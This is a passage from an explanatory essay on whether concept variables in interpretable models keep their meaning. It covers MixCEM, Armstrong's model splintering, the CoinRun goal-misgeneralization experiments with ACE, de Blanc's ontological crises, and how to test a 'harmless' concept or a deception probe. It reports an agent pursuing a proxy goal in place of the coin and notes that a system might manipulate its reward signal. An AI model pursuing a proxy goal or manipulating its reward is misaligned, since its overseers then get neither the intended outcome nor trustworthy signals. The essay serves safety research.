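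Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose a minimum standard for any concept model. After someone corrects a set of concepts, the model should be at least as accurate as the best predictor that uses only those concepts. If wing colour alone is enough to identify 30% of birds, a model given the correct wing colour should identify at least 30%, however bad the photographs are.

Their own model, MixCEM, usually meets this standard. It gives each concept a fixed list $\bar{c}$ and adds a list $r(x)$ that depends on the image $x$:

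$$c = \bar{c} + (1 - H(\hat{p}))\,r(x).$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the estimated probability that the concept is present, and $H$ is the uncertainty of that estimate in bits. The image-dependent list has a weight of 0.92 at a probability of 0.99, 0.53 at 0.9, and zero at 0.5, where only the fixed list is used. Noise that corrupts the image-dependent information also tends to make the estimates less certain, which lowers that list's weight.

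MixCEM reached 98% on clean animal photographs and 84% on noisy ones after all corrections, with only a tenth of the usual concepts. This was far better than the embedding model, but a gap between clean and noisy images remained. The method also depends on the model becoming less certain when an input is unfamiliar, so it offers little protection when the model is confidently wrong. Nor can anyone correct a concept that even an expert can no longer recognise.

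These experiments cover only image classifiers. In Steerling-8B, each known concept has a fixed vector, which should help. But the model's unknown concepts and residual depend on the text, and editing a known concept doesn't change them. Unfamiliar text could therefore cause the same kind of problem.

### When the signs of a concept come apart

Some new situations make a concept itself unclear, unlike noise in a photograph of a bird, which leaves the wings with a definite colour. In *Reward splintering for AI design*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argues that most descriptive labels stand for a collection of features that usually occur together. In his example, happy people tend to smile, say that they feel good and want their lives to go on as they are. As long as these signs occur together, the training data can't show which of them matter.

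If a drug made everybody smile, whatever they felt, smiling would no longer indicate happiness. Armstrong calls this kind of change "model splintering", and "reward splintering" if a system's reward depends on the affected label. A concept variable called "happiness" doesn't solve the problem, because a variable that tracks smiles could fit the same labels as well as one that tracks contentment.

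*Concept extrapolation key posts* defines concept extrapolation as the skill of taking a concept from a narrow training situation and extending it safely to a more general one. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong describes a continuum of cases. They range from a car in a new colour, which is obviously still a car, to changes in the basic categories for describing the world, after which it may be quite unclear what the old concept should mean. Armstrong hopes that an AI system could ask people about such cases at first and carry on alone once people can no longer give useful guidance, but that last step is the hardest to trust because nobody could check the system's answers.

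### The coin experiments

The published experiments use a much simpler concept. *CoinRun* is a video game in which a character starts on the left, avoids obstacles and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), researchers trained a program on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin elsewhere, the program could miss it and go to the end of the level. During training, going to the right-hand end had earned the same rewards as getting the coin.

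Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tried to solve this with an algorithm called ACE:

1. They trained a program on 100,000 levels with the coin on the right.
2. The program explored 50 levels with the coin in random places. It recorded images but received no rewards.
3. ACE compared the old and new images and produced two candidate goals, which corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin.
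4. A "prudent" version of the program pursued the average of the two goals. For another version, a person would look at a typical successful image for each goal and choose between them, and the program would then train on the chosen goal.

| Program | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
| ACE, prudent | 65.4% |
| ACE, with a person's choice | 71.7% |

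A single choice between two images improved the result by more than 12 percentage points over standard training. The program also turned back for coins that the standard program ignored, but it still missed the coin in 28% of levels. The researchers give no score for a program trained with real rewards on these levels, so it is hard to tell whether the misses came from a wrong goal or from difficult obstacles. ACE is proprietary, and the paper doesn't explain how it finds the candidate goals.

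A simpler remedy for this game is to vary the coin's position during training. According to *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a program trained with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of each level learned to collect coins anywhere. This works only if developers know in advance which features that occur together in training may later occur separately. ACE's approach doesn't require that, but the right meaning has to be among the candidates, and a person has to recognise it. That is easy for a coin, but happiness might have dozens of candidate meanings, and people would disagree about which was right.

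### When a goal's terms disappear

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, analyses the far end of Armstrong's continuum. Suppose that a system's goal is to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the system then adopts a quantum description of the world that contains no clearly defined atoms, its goal no longer refers to anything in that description. It can't plan until it has translated the goal. (Physicists did keep the concept of temperature after quantum theory, so a translation can exist.)

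Developers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the system's inputs, such as a reward signal, which stay the same when the system's picture of the world changes. De Blanc rejects this because people care about effects on the world, and the signal is only a proxy that the system might manipulate.

De Blanc translates states of the new model into states of the old one. If $U$ gives the value of each old state and $\phi$ maps new states to old ones, the value of a new state $s$ is $U(\phi(s))$. If the map is uncertain, the value is an average. A search program looks for maps in both directions that let each model predict the other's behaviour as accurately as possible.

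De Blanc's test uses a corridor that the system first represents as four cells and later discovers has five. The system can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between, and its goal is to stand at the right end. The last row of the table adds a different goal for comparison.

| New cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching old cell | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 3 | 4 |
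| Value if the goal is the right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Value if the goal is old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The method perfectly translates de Blanc's goal, the right end of the corridor, but this is an easy case because the system can detect when it is there. If the goal is old cell 2 instead, the new middle cell gets half the value, and neither model shows whether the designer wanted this. Human values seem more like this second case, because no sensor directly measures whether a life is going well.

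De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models, and offers it as a starting point. Replacing a model that has a concept layer raises a milder version of the same problem. The new model may use the same 33,732 concept names, but someone has to check that a rule written for the old "harmless" variable still works as intended.

### What a maintenance test would have to measure

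That check has to follow individual concepts, starting with those that safety rules depend on, because large changes in a small share of concepts barely move the average over the whole library. If 1% of Steerling-8B's known concepts, about 337 of them, fell from a label match of 4 to 1, the average would drop by only 0.03, which is less than the change between any two of its training stages.

For each of these concepts, people would label passages that the developers never train on. After every stage of training, the testers would count how many instances the variable misses and how many of its detections are wrong. They would also repeat the same edits and compare their effects on the intended behaviour and on everything else. These edits should include correcting a few concepts at a time, because Verghese and colleagues showed that partial corrections can do harm even in models trained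 to benefit from complete ones.

The testers would also have to look outside the labelled variables. If a separate classifier gets better at recovering "harmless" from the unknown concepts and the residual, the information has spread, and edits to the labelled variable may no longer control it. The independence loss does not detect nonlinear overlap of this kind.

To test whether a concept keeps its meaning when the world changes, the passages have to separate the concept from its usual signs. *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence in misalignment research, explains that some probes that seem to detect deception may instead respond to role-play or high-stakes vocabulary, and that probes can also fail when the text contains negations or comes from a new domain. A good test set would therefore include honest texts about lying and deceptive texts about ordinary topics such as gardening.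 It would also include cases where people disagree, to see whether the variable becomes uncertain or gives a confident answer.

Building the test takes a lot of human work, because people would have to judge 200 passages for each of 50 concepts, or 10,000 passages in total. Covering all the known concepts in the same way would take almost 7 million judgements. The testers would also need new passages whenever the old ones ended up in the training data.
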